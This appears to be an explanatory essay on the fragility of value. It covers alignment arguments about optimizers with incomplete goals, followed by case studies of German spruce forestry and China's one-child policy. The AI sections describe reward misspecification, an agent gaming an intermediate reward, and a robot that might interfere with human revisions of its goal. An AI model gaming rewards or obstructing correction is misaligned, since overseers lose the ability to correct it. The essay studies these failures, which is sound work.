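# People who maximize a single value: human fanaticism and the fragility of value

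## Why leaving out one value can ruin an optimized world

The fragility of value is the claim that leaving out one thing people value can make a strongly optimized future nearly worthless. The idea comes from the study of artificial intelligence, where researchers ask what would happen if a very capable machine pursued a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Their standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns all matter into paperclips because it values nothing else.

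People can have narrow goals too. An explicit value is a goal that a person can state in a sentence and treats as all that matters, unlike the many unstated things the same person cares about. Most people with a favorite goal are satisficers, who stop when they have enough, while a maximizer always wants more. Foresters have managed woods for timber alone, governments have planned births to meet a population target, and a few thinkers have proposed filling the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Whether such people are dangerous in the same way as the paperclip maximizer depends on which premises of the original argument hold for humans. Fanaticism here means the ideological kind, which combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. Decision theorists use the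 same word for something unrelated, the chasing of tiny chances of vast payoffs.

### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals.) He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pursuits he could never understand, but he thought that such variety would exist only if something wanted it to.

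Yudkowsky described three minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. The first lacks boredom, so it finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time. The second knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels as if it is making a discovery or helping a friend when there is no discovery or friend. The third cares about everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether this third mind is possible.

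"A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote, adding that only some blows would do this. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he ranked sympathy, boredom and consciousness first among the things whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. Even boredom is hard to specify, because people want novelty but do not want to tire of activities such as breathing.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind need not get bored, because exploring is useful only up to a point. An efficient maximizer tries alternatives for as long as doing so helps, then repeats the best one it has found. The human appetite for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution. The maximizer also would not notice that its goal was defective and repair it, because the missing value is the standard it would need to judge the goal.

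The essay is closer to a conclusion than a proof, and Yudkowsky referred readers to about three quarters of his earlier posts for the defense. In particular, readers need an explanation of why anyone would push a goal so far that the omission matters, and why losing one value should damage the others.

### Why a goal can work well until someone pursues it without limit

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that the closest thing he had seen to a formal argument for fragility was the literature on extremal Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the thing valued in ordinary conditions, but the correlation breaks down under extreme optimization. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant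 later divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The extremal problem differs from the milder, regressional problem of an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. Height is an imperfect guide to skill, so the coach will miss some good players, but he can allow for that with ordinary statistics. In the extremal case, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes outside the observed range, which makes the failure much harder to anticipate.

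Parents who judge a childhood by school marks can do so for years without harm, because within the usual range of marks, a child who does well is often also one who sleeps enough, has friends and is curious about things. But the childhood with the highest possible marks is probably one without enough sleep or any friends, and the parents would have had no warning of this from their earlier experience.

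Explicit moral principles follow the same pattern. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and end up on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. A person who adopts any one of these systems as the whole of morality will behave much like their neighbors as long as they face only ordinary choices. Most people never face any other kind, because they lack the means to take their system further.

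Carlsmith sets out the extreme case roughly as follows. A slightly wrong goal correlates with the true one within a restricted set of options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger set, where the correlation fails. A top score on the wrong goal is then no evidence of true value, so we should expect the result to be worth as much as a random point in the larger set, and a random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing. He does not consider this argument airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation fails.

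El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the tail is long, pushing the measure ever higher can harm the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. So not every imperfect goal fails at the extreme.

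### A worked example

A small model shows why the loss of one value can take the rest with it. A person divides resources evenly between x, her one explicit value, and y, everything else worth having. Let each start at 1, and let true value be the square root of x times y. The two then need each other: with none of one, any amount of the other is worth nothing. If she moves a share s of y into x, then x becomes 1 + s, y becomes 1 − s, and true value becomes

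√((1 + s)(1 − s)) = √(1 − s²).

| Share moved, s | Her explicit value, x | Everything else, y | True value if it is √(xy) | True value if it is x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 87% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 44% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

At s = 0.1 she has 10 percent more of what she says she wants and has lost half a percent of true value. Anyone who checked her principle against its results at this stage would find little wrong with it, and even at s = 0.5 a defender could call the loss acceptable. For small s the loss is about s²/2, but the curve steepens without limit as s approaches 1, and the last tenth of the shift destroys more value than the first eight tenths together. Because x climbs steadily from 1 to 2 throughout the shift, a person who watches only x sees only progress.

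The last column changes one assumption, making true value x + y. The total is then 2 at every s, so she can convert everything into x without loss. Her zeal and power are the same in both columns. The columns differ only in whether both values are needed, as food and water are, or one can replace the other, as money in two bank accounts can.

Philosophers disagree about the ethical question of which column is closer to the truth. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, calls a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes near the best and "easygoing" if a wide range does. It concludes that most plausible views are fussy and that more reflection would probably not change this. The essay belongs to the series *Better Futures*, in which MacAskill (2025) devotes a section to value as the product of factors, as in the square-root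 case. But these arguments are about which moral views are plausible, and someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good would answer that there is no y to lose.

### The general theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so nobody can have more of everything. The robot then raises its score on the goal for as long as it can.

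They show that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its minimum, because as long as some of it remains, the robot can trade a little of it for more of something on its list. This isn't always disastrous, as the x + y column shows. The main theorem gives conditions under which the human's total utility eventually falls below any level, however low, regardless of the starting point, which attributes are on the list, or what method the robot uses.

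The result requires some demanding assumptions. The goal must be incomplete and stay fixed, and at least one of the missing attributes must be able to fall far enough. For any given level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must also be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The x + y case fails this last condition. If y has no lower limit, x can increase forever while y falls by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged.

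The argument does not assume that the values depend on each other. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website recommends content and its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is simply the sum of the four. Each additional unit of one attribute uses up more of a shared limit than the last, because the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to pursue revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes.

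An even division gives 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If the system puts everything into two attributes, each reaches about 7.1 and the total is about 14.1, or 71 percent of the even division. This loss is substantial, but it doesn't ruin the world. The total can fall without limit only if a neglected attribute can keep falling past zero, as when a community goes from indifference to hatred. Leaving out a value can therefore be ruinous either because the other values needed it or because its opposite can grow very large.

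Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to make disaster no longer guaranteed. If the robot can hold the unlisted attributes constant, every gain on its goal is a true gain, but this means protecting a large set of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the human can revise the goal at regular intervals, each time listing the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. This brings steady improvement up to a point, provided that the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the human's reactions, and does not interfere with the revisions.

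### Are the examples unusual?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected that the standard illustrations all involve one odd kind of mistake, in which somebody describes the good and omits an entire item, such as consciousness. Carlsmith calls these quite specific ways of being slightly different. Grace compared them to a description of a face that omits the nostrils. A modern learning system that has seen many faces instead gets everything slightly wrong, and the result still looks like a face. She also argued that the illustrations assume a sudden takeover by a machine whose values then never change. Without the takeover, the outcome depends on how fast the error does harm compared with how fast people can correct it.

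Defenders of the argument reply that a typical output is the wrong test. A system that produces convincing faces when asked for a face may produce noise when asked for the most face-like image possible. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while "optimizing too hard" leads out of the typical range. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether anyone needs to ask for the maximum.

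There is also evidence that mistakes other than omission can be severe. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty goals for trained agents into those that give the right things the wrong weights, those that use the wrong features to capture a concept, and those that measure over too narrow a domain. An example of the first kind is an agent that manages traffic and gives too much weight to either commuting time or carbon emissions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a large reward by passing through an intermediate state. If its goal gives even a small reward for the intermediate state itself, the best policy under that goal is to stay there forever, where the true reward is −1 per step. This goal includes everything it should, but it also treats a means as slightly good in itself, as a miser does with money.

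On the other side, *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, concedes that small changes to a goal usually have small effects. If value falls off smoothly from a single best point, a slight error in the goal moves the optimum slightly and loses little value. But putting a minus sign in front of the whole goal is also a tiny change to the specification, and it produces the worst possible world.

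A near miss is a goal close to the right one whose full pursuit still loses most of what matters, or does worse than an indifferent goal would. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom is the first kind. A goal of keeping as many people alive as possible, whether or not their lives are bearable, could be the second kind, because it might leave billions of people suffering, while a paperclip maximizer would leave nobody alive to suffer.

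Grace's objection is serious for machines that learn their values from examples. It has much less force against a person with an explicit value, because such a person does leave values out, by treating one of them as the only one. Grace's other point, about the speed of correction, applies fully to people, who have rarely been able to impose one goal faster than anyone could object.

### Whose values are lost

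In the worked example, "true value" was not any particular person's. When we discuss people, we have to say whose values we mean, because a single-minded pursuit can create two different gaps.

There may be a gap between the value a person states and their fuller values. A man who says that only money matters may also love his daughter, and if he turned the whole world into money, he would lose her too. He says he values only x, but he cares about something closer to √(xy), so he would be ruined by his own standards. The gap can show in his regret, or in exceptions he makes without admitting them. Idealized reflection, meaning what he would want after learning more and thinking longer, could close it.

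One person's values may also differ from other people's. Suppose a woman has thought for years and still cares only about x. Moving everything into x doubles what she cares about, and she has nothing to regret. Her neighbor, whose values are √(xy), gets zero from the same world, which has no y. Further reflection might not help, because she has made no mistake for it to uncover. Carlsmith asks on these grounds whether people might be paperclip maximizers relative to one another. To be protected, the neighbor needs some power to refuse or something to offer her in exchange.

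## German scientific forestry: growing trees for timber alone

Scientific forestry is the management of woodland by measurement and calculation to secure a steady supply of wood. Officials in Prussia, Saxony and other German states developed it from the 1760s, and foresters in France, British India and the United States later took it as their model. The political scientist James C. Scott opened his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with it as a parable of what can happen when a state manages something complicated for one product. Timber was the explicit goal only of the foresters' work, and nobody thought it was all that mattered in life. But the effects of this forestry have had two centuries to appear, much longer than for most attempts to maximize one thing.

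### Reducing a forest to a quantity of wood

German princes drew much of their income from forests, and their subjects needed wood for heating, building and making iron and glass. After the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, officials feared the supply would run out. Many had studied the "cameral sciences", a university training in state finance, and wanted to know how much wood a forest held and how much they could cut each year. The historian Henry Lowood tells the story in a chapter of *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990), edited by Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider.

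Foresters already had a simple method based on area. If trees needed sixty years to grow, the forester divided the forest into sixty plots and cut one each year, assuming that equal plots would give equal amounts of wood. This worked reasonably well for brushwood cut every few years but badly for tall old timber, because the older the trees, the more the plots differed.

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, estimated the wood in a forest by counting its trees by size. His assistants walked through the forest side by side, a few yards apart, carrying birch nails in a different color for each size of tree. Each man judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with a nail of the matching color. In the evening Beckmann subtracted the leftover nails from the original supply to get the number of trees of each size, then multiplied each number by the usual yield for that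 size.

Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor, replaced this experience with geometry. He treated a tree as a cone, so that a trunk with diameter d at the base and height h contains

V = πd²h / 12.

Foresters had commonly valued trees in proportion to their diameter. Under Oettelt's formula, a trunk twice as thick as another of the same height holds four times as much wood. He also chopped up stacks of cordwood to measure the gaps between the logs, and found that about 15 percent of a stack was air.

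Foresters used many such measurements to construct the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, and printed tables of its dimensions. A forester who knew the height and circumference of a typical sixty-year-old pine on good soil could look up how much wood it contained. Heinrich Cotta, who ran his own forestry school, wanted foresters to practice until they could match a tree to its entry in the table at a glance.

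Lowood reports that these writers did not worry about errors in individual trees, because they expected the errors to cancel out over a whole forest. Random differences, such as a crooked trunk here and a thick one there, do cancel out, but a change that affects all the trees in the same direction, such as a gradual loss of soil fertility, does not.

### Making the forest match the tables

Georg Ludwig Hartig, who wrote instructions for Prussia's forest surveyors, told foresters to "always deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood". Under this principle, known as sustained yield, foresters sought the largest harvest that the forest could repeat indefinitely. Cotta treated the standing trees as capital and the yearly growth as interest, and a good forester was supposed to cut only the interest.

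To know the interest in advance, a forester had to predict growth over a century or more, which is far easier if each plot holds one species of one age. Foresters therefore cleared mixed woods in stages and replanted them, often with Norway spruce or Scots pine in straight rows. In a forest that Cotta used as his example, the plan turned irregular stands into a regular grid over several decades. This arrangement also let foresters place older blocks where they would shelter younger ones from the wind. Later calculations of the financial return on land led owners to favor fast-growing conifers even more. Whole forests came to resemble the standard tree, which had started as an average of very different trees.

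Scott lists what this accounting left out. Villagers had used leaves as fodder, twigs for bedding and fencing, bark and roots for medicine and tanning, and sap for resin. They grazed animals under the trees, gathered fallen nuts, and hunted and trapped game. The tables also omitted undergrowth, insects, fungi and soil life. The officials knew about the villagers' uses, which had long made it hard to say exactly where the forest began and ended, but they knew much less about the soil.

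### The second generation of trees

The first rotation, meaning the period from planting to felling, was a success. Many pure stands grew very well, and straight trunks of equal age were easy to fell, transport and sell. For what came afterward, Scott relies on the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote a 52-page survey called *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968). In the passage that Scott quotes, Plochmann says that pure spruce commonly fell by one or two site classes over two or three generations, which meant a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. (A site class grades land by how well trees grow on it, usually judged by their height at a given age.)

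According to Plochmann, spruce roots are shallow, but the first spruces planted on former hardwood soil could follow the deep channels left by the old hardwood roots. They also fed on the mild humus from decades of fallen leaves. The second generation had neither advantage. The soil had become compacted, so the roots stayed near the surface. Spruce needles rot slowly and form an acid layer, which washes nutrients out of the soil and harms the organisms that would otherwise break the needles down, so the layer builds up faster.

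In Cotta's terms, the foresters had counted the trees, but not the soil, as capital. The first spruce crop grew partly by using up fertility that the old forest had built up in the soil, but the foresters recorded the whole crop as interest.

The long growth cycle made this very hard to see. In a forest of 100 plots with a 100-year rotation, the forester clears and replants one plot each year. All the timber comes from the old forest for the first century and from first-generation spruce for the second, so no second-generation spruce reaches the sawmill until about year 200. Someone who measured the young trees might notice poor growth in year 130, thirty years after the second planting, but by then the old forest would have been gone for thirty years. Real rotations were often shorter, and Plochmann put the delay before the damage became clear at about a century, still longer than any forester's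 career.

By the 1880s some German foresters were warning about disease and depleted soil in monocultures, and Lowood describes growing resistance to the mathematical system after a series of natural disasters. Scott adds that later foresters tried to replace what had disappeared by putting up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees and raising ant colonies to release in the woods. He thinks the results were mixed because the forests still lacked diversity.

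The figure of 20 to 30 percent deserves some caution. Scott took the quotation from Chris Maser's *The Redesigned Forest*. A reviewer of the book in the Canadian Book Review Annual accuses Maser of repeating "many of the half-truths and myths" about forestry, but grants that he identifies some real problems. That is no reason to distrust Plochmann, who knew German forests well, but he was reporting what foresters had frequently observed, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of pure and mixed stands on the same soil. Researchers in southern Bavaria have also recorded spruce stands whose site class improved, so the decline is not universal.

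### Scott's four conditions

Scott used the forest to introduce a theory about much larger disasters, such as the collectivization of Soviet farms. He argued that the worst planning disasters combine four conditions. First, the state simplifies nature and society so that officials can record and control them. Second, its planners believe in high modernism, Scott's term for confidently redesigning nature and society according to a simplified scientific plan. Third, the state is authoritarian, so it is willing and able to force the plan through. Fourth, civil society is too weak to resist. Scott considered simplification alone an ordinary tool of government, and thought a state could not run a vaccination campaign or a welfare system without it.

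Forestry meets the first condition completely and the others only in part. Some foresters were very confident. Johann Wilhelm Hossfeld, a mathematics teacher, held that nature makes no leaps, so a formula based on about a dozen careful observations could replace a count of every tree. Cotta was more doubtful. He asked how anyone could predict a harvest that depended on "a thousand accidental events", and he designed plans that foresters could adjust to local conditions. The German princes did not rule democratically, but villagers near the forests kept grazing animals and taking firewood, and Scott acknowledges that officials could not police such large areas.

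Scott's remedy is to respect *metis*, a Greek word he uses for practical knowledge gained through long experience in a particular place. His best-known example is the advice Native Americans reportedly gave European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a fixed almanac date, this rule adjusts to an early or late spring.

German villagers could have told the officials exactly what their villages would lose if spruce replaced the old woods. But they probably could not have predicted that the second generation of spruce would decline, because no one had yet seen two generations of pure spruce grow on hardwood soil.

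### Objections from historians and reviewers

Retellings have simplified the parable. Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), a widely read summary of Scott, describes the rationalists of eighteenth-century Prussia deciding to clear all the forests and plant identical Norway spruces in a rectangular grid. The foresters actually spent decades measuring the forests they already had, and their plans took generations to carry out. Knigge, a professor of forestry at Göttingen, argued in the 1960s that German foresters had generally tried to introduce as many suitable species as possible. He was defending his own profession, and the large areas of pure spruce are evidence against his claim for the country as a whole, but practice clearly varied.

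It varied partly because no single authority was in charge. Hölzl and Oosthoek point out in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, their introduction to a volume on the region's forest history, that German forests were under central administration only in the Nazi period and in communist East Germany. The science wasn't purely German either. *Der 'deutsche Wald' als Produkt eines transnationalen Wissenstransfers* traces exchanges with other countries, including German translations in the 1760s of the French writer Duhamel du Monceau. These findings weaken the picture of one state imposing one plan, but they don't change what is known about the biology of spruce.

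What the plantations replaced matters more. If the old woods were already ruined, it is unfair to compare spruce rows with a flourishing mixed forest. Foresters who wrote histories of their field claimed that overuse made scientific forestry necessary. Hölzl and Oosthoek treat this claim as a stock theme of such histories, but they also report that forest cover stopped shrinking and began to recover earlier in the German states than in Britain or the Netherlands. In parts of northern Germany, foresters planted pine on devastated heath with very acid soil, where few other trees would have grown and the land would probably have stayed heath otherwise.

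The commentary *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) defends Scott against the charge that he is hostile to science, arguing that he opposes authoritarian power and wants planners to trust the people affected by their plans. This summarizes the book fairly but fits the forests less well, since private owners with no power over anyone have made the same choice as the state. A *Science* article by Gabriel Popkin, excerpted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), describes a couple who bought nearly 500 hectares of forest in eastern Germany in 2002. They planned to cut and sell the rows of tall spruce on one hillside. Within a few years the trees were gone and brambles covered the slope.

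### The dieback since 2018

That hillside was part of a much wider loss. Greenfield (2026) reports in *Germany's dying forests are losing their ability to absorb CO2* that bark beetles have killed vast numbers of spruces in the Harz mountains since 2018, after droughts and heatwaves made the outbreak possible. The damage has led Germans to question the monocultures that their country pioneered, and Greenfield writes that replanting the same way is no longer an option. Second- and third-generation spruce planted outside its natural range also died on a large scale in the northeast of the Czech Republic at the end of the twentieth century.

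The Harz spruces died suddenly because foresters had planted trees with the same weakness across a whole region, whereas the spruces Plochmann described grew more slowly because the soil had deteriorated. Suppose that each tree species has a 10 percent chance per decade of meeting a pest that destroys it. A forest of one species then has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. A forest divided equally among four species has the same expected loss, but if the pests strike independently, its chance of losing everything is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The two forests would look the same in a table of average yields. The real advantage of mixing is smaller than this, because a severe drought weakens many species at once. The foresters of 1800 also could not have foreseen the present climate, so their method better explains why the losses were so uniform than why they happened now.

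### Timber as a single value

In the old woods, heavy timber growth went together with healthy soil, and the connection weakened once foresters selected for timber alone. In that respect, the forest resembles extremal Goodhart. But a loss of 20 to 30 percent is much smaller than the near-total loss that the fragility argument predicts, and even the dead stands of the Harz can grow back as a different kind of forest.

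The foresters also never tried to produce as much timber as possible, which would have meant planting spruce over fields and towns. Hartig wanted to balance what the forests produced with what people needed, and foresters worked beside farmers, hunters and finance ministers who had other uses for the land. The foresters argued openly about methods, and many changed their minds when the trees did badly, so they were not fanatics either. We therefore cannot learn from this case what someone with absolute certainty and no limits would have done with the same tables.

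Timber depended on the soil, so neglecting it eventually reduced the harvest, the one quantity the foresters were watching. They therefore noticed the omission and had a reason of their own to correct it. The villagers' losses did not reduce the harvest, so a forester who looked only at timber could have gone on forever excluding families who used the forest to graze pigs or gather medicinal bark, without finding anything wrong in his accounts.

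## China's one-child policy: a population target computed by missile scientists

Under the one-child policy, the Chinese government limited births, with many exceptions, from 1980 to 2015. Supporters justified the policy with computer projections that Song Jian, an engineer who had worked on missiles, made with a small group of colleagues. Officials tried to make families fit a population target, much as the foresters of Prussia and Saxony had made woods fit their tables, but families could resist or hide their children from the count.

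### Birth planning before Song

The Chinese state was already limiting births by force in the 1970s. Mao Zedong had complained in 1957 that factories had plans for cloth, tables and steel, but "there is no plan for producing humans". His interest faded during the Great Leap Forward and then returned. After 1970 his government ran a campaign under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". In the cities, women had to wait until 25 to marry and men until 27 or 28. Couples had to leave at least four years between births, and could have no more than two children in the cities or three in the countryside.

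*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes local birth planning workers who recorded each woman's contraceptive use and menstrual cycles to catch unauthorized pregnancies early. Some factories had quotas for babies as well as products. The total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates lasted all her life, fell from almost six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself.

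The leaders who followed Mao wanted to raise income per person as fast as they could. According to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*, Deng Xiaoping set a target in February 1980 of 1.2 billion people and zero population growth by 2000, to help quadruple income per person over the same twenty years.

### From missiles to births

Most accounts of Song's role draw on the research of Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who studied China's population politics for two decades. Song had trained in Moscow in cybernetics, the science of controlling machines and other systems. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010) notes that his patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. During the Cultural Revolution, which wrecked much of Chinese academic life, military officials sent Song to a launch site in the Gobi Desert to keep him safe, but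 demographers had no such protection. By the late 1970s, Song had computers and political connections that few population specialists could match.

According to a 2024 press report on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity, Song Jian visited the University of Twente in the Netherlands in 1975 and met Geert Jan Olsder, a mathematician. Olsder had written a paper, "Population planning; a distributed time optimal control problem", which FEE, a free-market advocacy group, dates to 1973. The two met again in Finland three years later. Warnings that the world's resources were limited had inspired Olsder and his colleagues. The best known of these was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for an international group called the Club of Rome. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, whereas American newspapers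 had usually presented the policy as the work of a repressive communist regime.

A control theory problem has three parts: a system that changes over time, something an engineer can adjust, and a state the engineer wants the system to reach. For a missile, these are its position and speed, its steering, and the location of the target. For a population, they are the number of people at each age, the number of children per woman, and the desired size in some future year. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song used the same formulas for both and changed only the inputs.

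### One projection, step by step

A projection of this kind starts from the number of people at each age. It also needs the death rate at each age, the share of babies who are girls, and the ages at which women have their children. Every year, the people who survive become a year older, and women of childbearing age add a new group of babies:

births = F × (w₁₅h₁₅ + w₁₆h₁₆ + … + w₄₉h₄₉)

Here w₂₅ is the number of women aged 25, h₂₅ is the share of a woman's lifetime births that occurs at that age, and F is the total number of children she has. In the simplest version, everything except F follows a fixed schedule, so F is the input used to control the population. The computer repeats the step for each year.

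In late 1979 Song began sending officials reports with the results. He calculated that China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. A rough calculation shows where such a number comes from. Of a woman's three children, about 1.4 are daughters who live to become mothers, so each generation is 1.4 times as large as the one before. At 28 years per generation, a century has about 3.6 generations, so the 1980 population of roughly 980 million grows by a factor of 1.4^3.6, or about 3.4, to about 3.3 billion. Much of the remaining difference comes from the large number of children and teenagers in China in 1980 who had not yet started families.

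The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of three children per woman was already out of date. Fertility had halved in ten years and was below three when Song sent his first reports. To reach 4.26 billion, it would have to rise slightly and then stay constant for a century, even if more women moved to cities or went to school. A critic of the policy, writing in the Taipei Times (2023), thinks the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without official limits. That is also only an estimate, but it allows birth rates to keep falling as countries get richer, as they have almost everywhere. Greenhalgh adds that China had no reliable population data at the time, so even the starting figures were doubtful.

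### Where the ideal number came from

To set a target for the control problem, Song's group estimated how many people China's economy and natural resources could support in a century. Their ideal population was roughly 650 to 700 million, about 30 percent below the population at the time. To reach it by about 2080, China would need a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than two. Even with two children per couple, the population would have kept growing for decades, because so many young people had yet to become parents.

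The 4.26 billion figure follows from the starting data and a fixed birth rate, so anyone can check it. The 700 million figure depends on guesses about harvests and technology a hundred years ahead, and on a judgment about how to weigh more lives against a higher standard of living. Equations can give the birth rate that leads to 700 million people, but they cannot show that 700 million is better than a billion. Missile engineers have little practice with that kind of question because other people normally set the goals for their work.

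Greenhalgh writes in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only way out. On 25 September 1980, the Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to limit themselves to one child. This request soon became compulsory for most couples (Gu and Cai 2011).

### What the target left out

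A couple whom officials force to stop at one child contributes as much to a population target for 2080 as a couple who choose to stop. In 1983, the worst year, Chinese clinics carried out 20.7 million sterilizations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million insertions of contraceptive devices, about 53 million procedures in total, compared with 30.6 million in 1979. Some people wanted these procedures, but only the campaign explains such a sudden rise. The abuses went on for decades. In 2012, a photograph spread across the Chinese internet of Feng Jianmei lying in a hospital bed beside the daughter whom officials had forced her to abort at seven months.

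The official wording was milder than the practice. In *What a Picture of China's One-Child Policy Leaves Out*, Greenhalgh notes that the official verb was *tichang*, "to advocate". She also lists what American newspapers reported over the following decades, including pregnant women fleeing their homes, parents abandoning babies, and traffickers selling them.

Projections like Song's treat the share of girls among newborns as constant. In China it fell, because many parents who could have only one or two children wanted to be sure of a son. Normally, about 105 or 106 boys are born for every 100 girls. China's recorded ratio peaked at about 118 from 2002 to 2008, and demographers' estimates for the early 2000s ranged from 113 to 123. At a natural ratio of 106, 118 boys would come with about 111 girls, so about one girl in ten was missing from the records. Parents had aborted some of these girls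 and hidden others from the authorities, and researchers disagree about the proportions. South Korea and India had no one-child rule but also recorded too few girls, so China would probably have had some imbalance without the policy.

The ratio had fallen to 111.5 by 2025, according to *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (Wu, 2026), a news report on the National Health Commission's annual bulletin. The bulletin also reports that 15.9 percent of people were 65 or over, almost as many as were 15 or under. A population that shrinks through low birth rates must age as it shrinks. A country of 700 million could have a normal mix of ages or be one-third retired, and a target that specifies only the total does not distinguish between the two. An only child may also have to look after two parents and four grandparents, with no brothers or sisters to share the work.

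China recorded 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025 and ended the year with 1.40489 billion people, according to official yearbook figures in Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026). Miao's *China's population falls for fourth straight year* reports that births were the lowest since records began in 1949. The United Nations now expects China to have 633 million people in 2100, down from its earlier projection of 771 million, according to the Bush Center's *The middling kingdom*. If the new projection is right, China will reach the population that Song's group considered ideal about twenty years later than the group planned. The government no longer wants a population that small and offers childcare subsidies to encourage births.

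### The dispute over 400 million births

Chinese officials have long claimed that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. The figure is based on a 1990s study by the state birth-planning commission. Its researchers extended the slow decline in the birth rate from 1950 to 1970 as a straight line, then subtracted the actual births from the number this line projected, which gave 338 million for the years from 1970 to 1998. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with births prevented by the campaign of the 1970s.

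Whyte, Wang and Cai call the claim "entirely bogus". They compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but did not force people to have fewer children. By 1998 the birth rate in those countries had fallen to about 22 per thousand people, below the 28.4 that the commission had assumed for China without birth limits. China's actual rate was 15.6. Replacing the commission's assumed rate with the other countries' rate cuts the gap for that year by about half, before accounting for China's much faster economic growth.

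Whyte and his colleagues also argue that most of the decline came too early for the policy to have caused it. Fertility fell by about three children per woman in the 1970s and by only about 1.3 in the three decades after 1980, so at least 70 percent of the fall came before the policy began. They still think coercion was the main cause of the drop in the 1970s, and that economic development caused most of the rest.

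The one-child rule may have raised fertility at first. Ma Yingtong, a researcher on the birth planning commission's panel of experts, describes a rebound in 1981 and 1982 under the heading "haste does not bring success". While officials concentrated on the number of children, they stopped enforcing late marriage, and a new marriage law made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage dropped by about two years, and earlier marriage accounted for at least 16 percent of the rise in fertility in 1981. A simple projection also holds fixed the age at which women have children.

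Daniel Goodkind, an analyst at the US Census Bureau who published independently, defended a number close to the official one. According to *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017), he estimated that birth planning since 1970 had reduced China's population by 360 to 520 million, and that the reduction could approach a billion by 2060 as the effect passed to later generations. He based this on the same 16 countries, plus India and Vietnam. But he also assumed that without the one-child policy, fertility would have jumped from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.0 in 1980, as couples married earlier and had births they had postponed.

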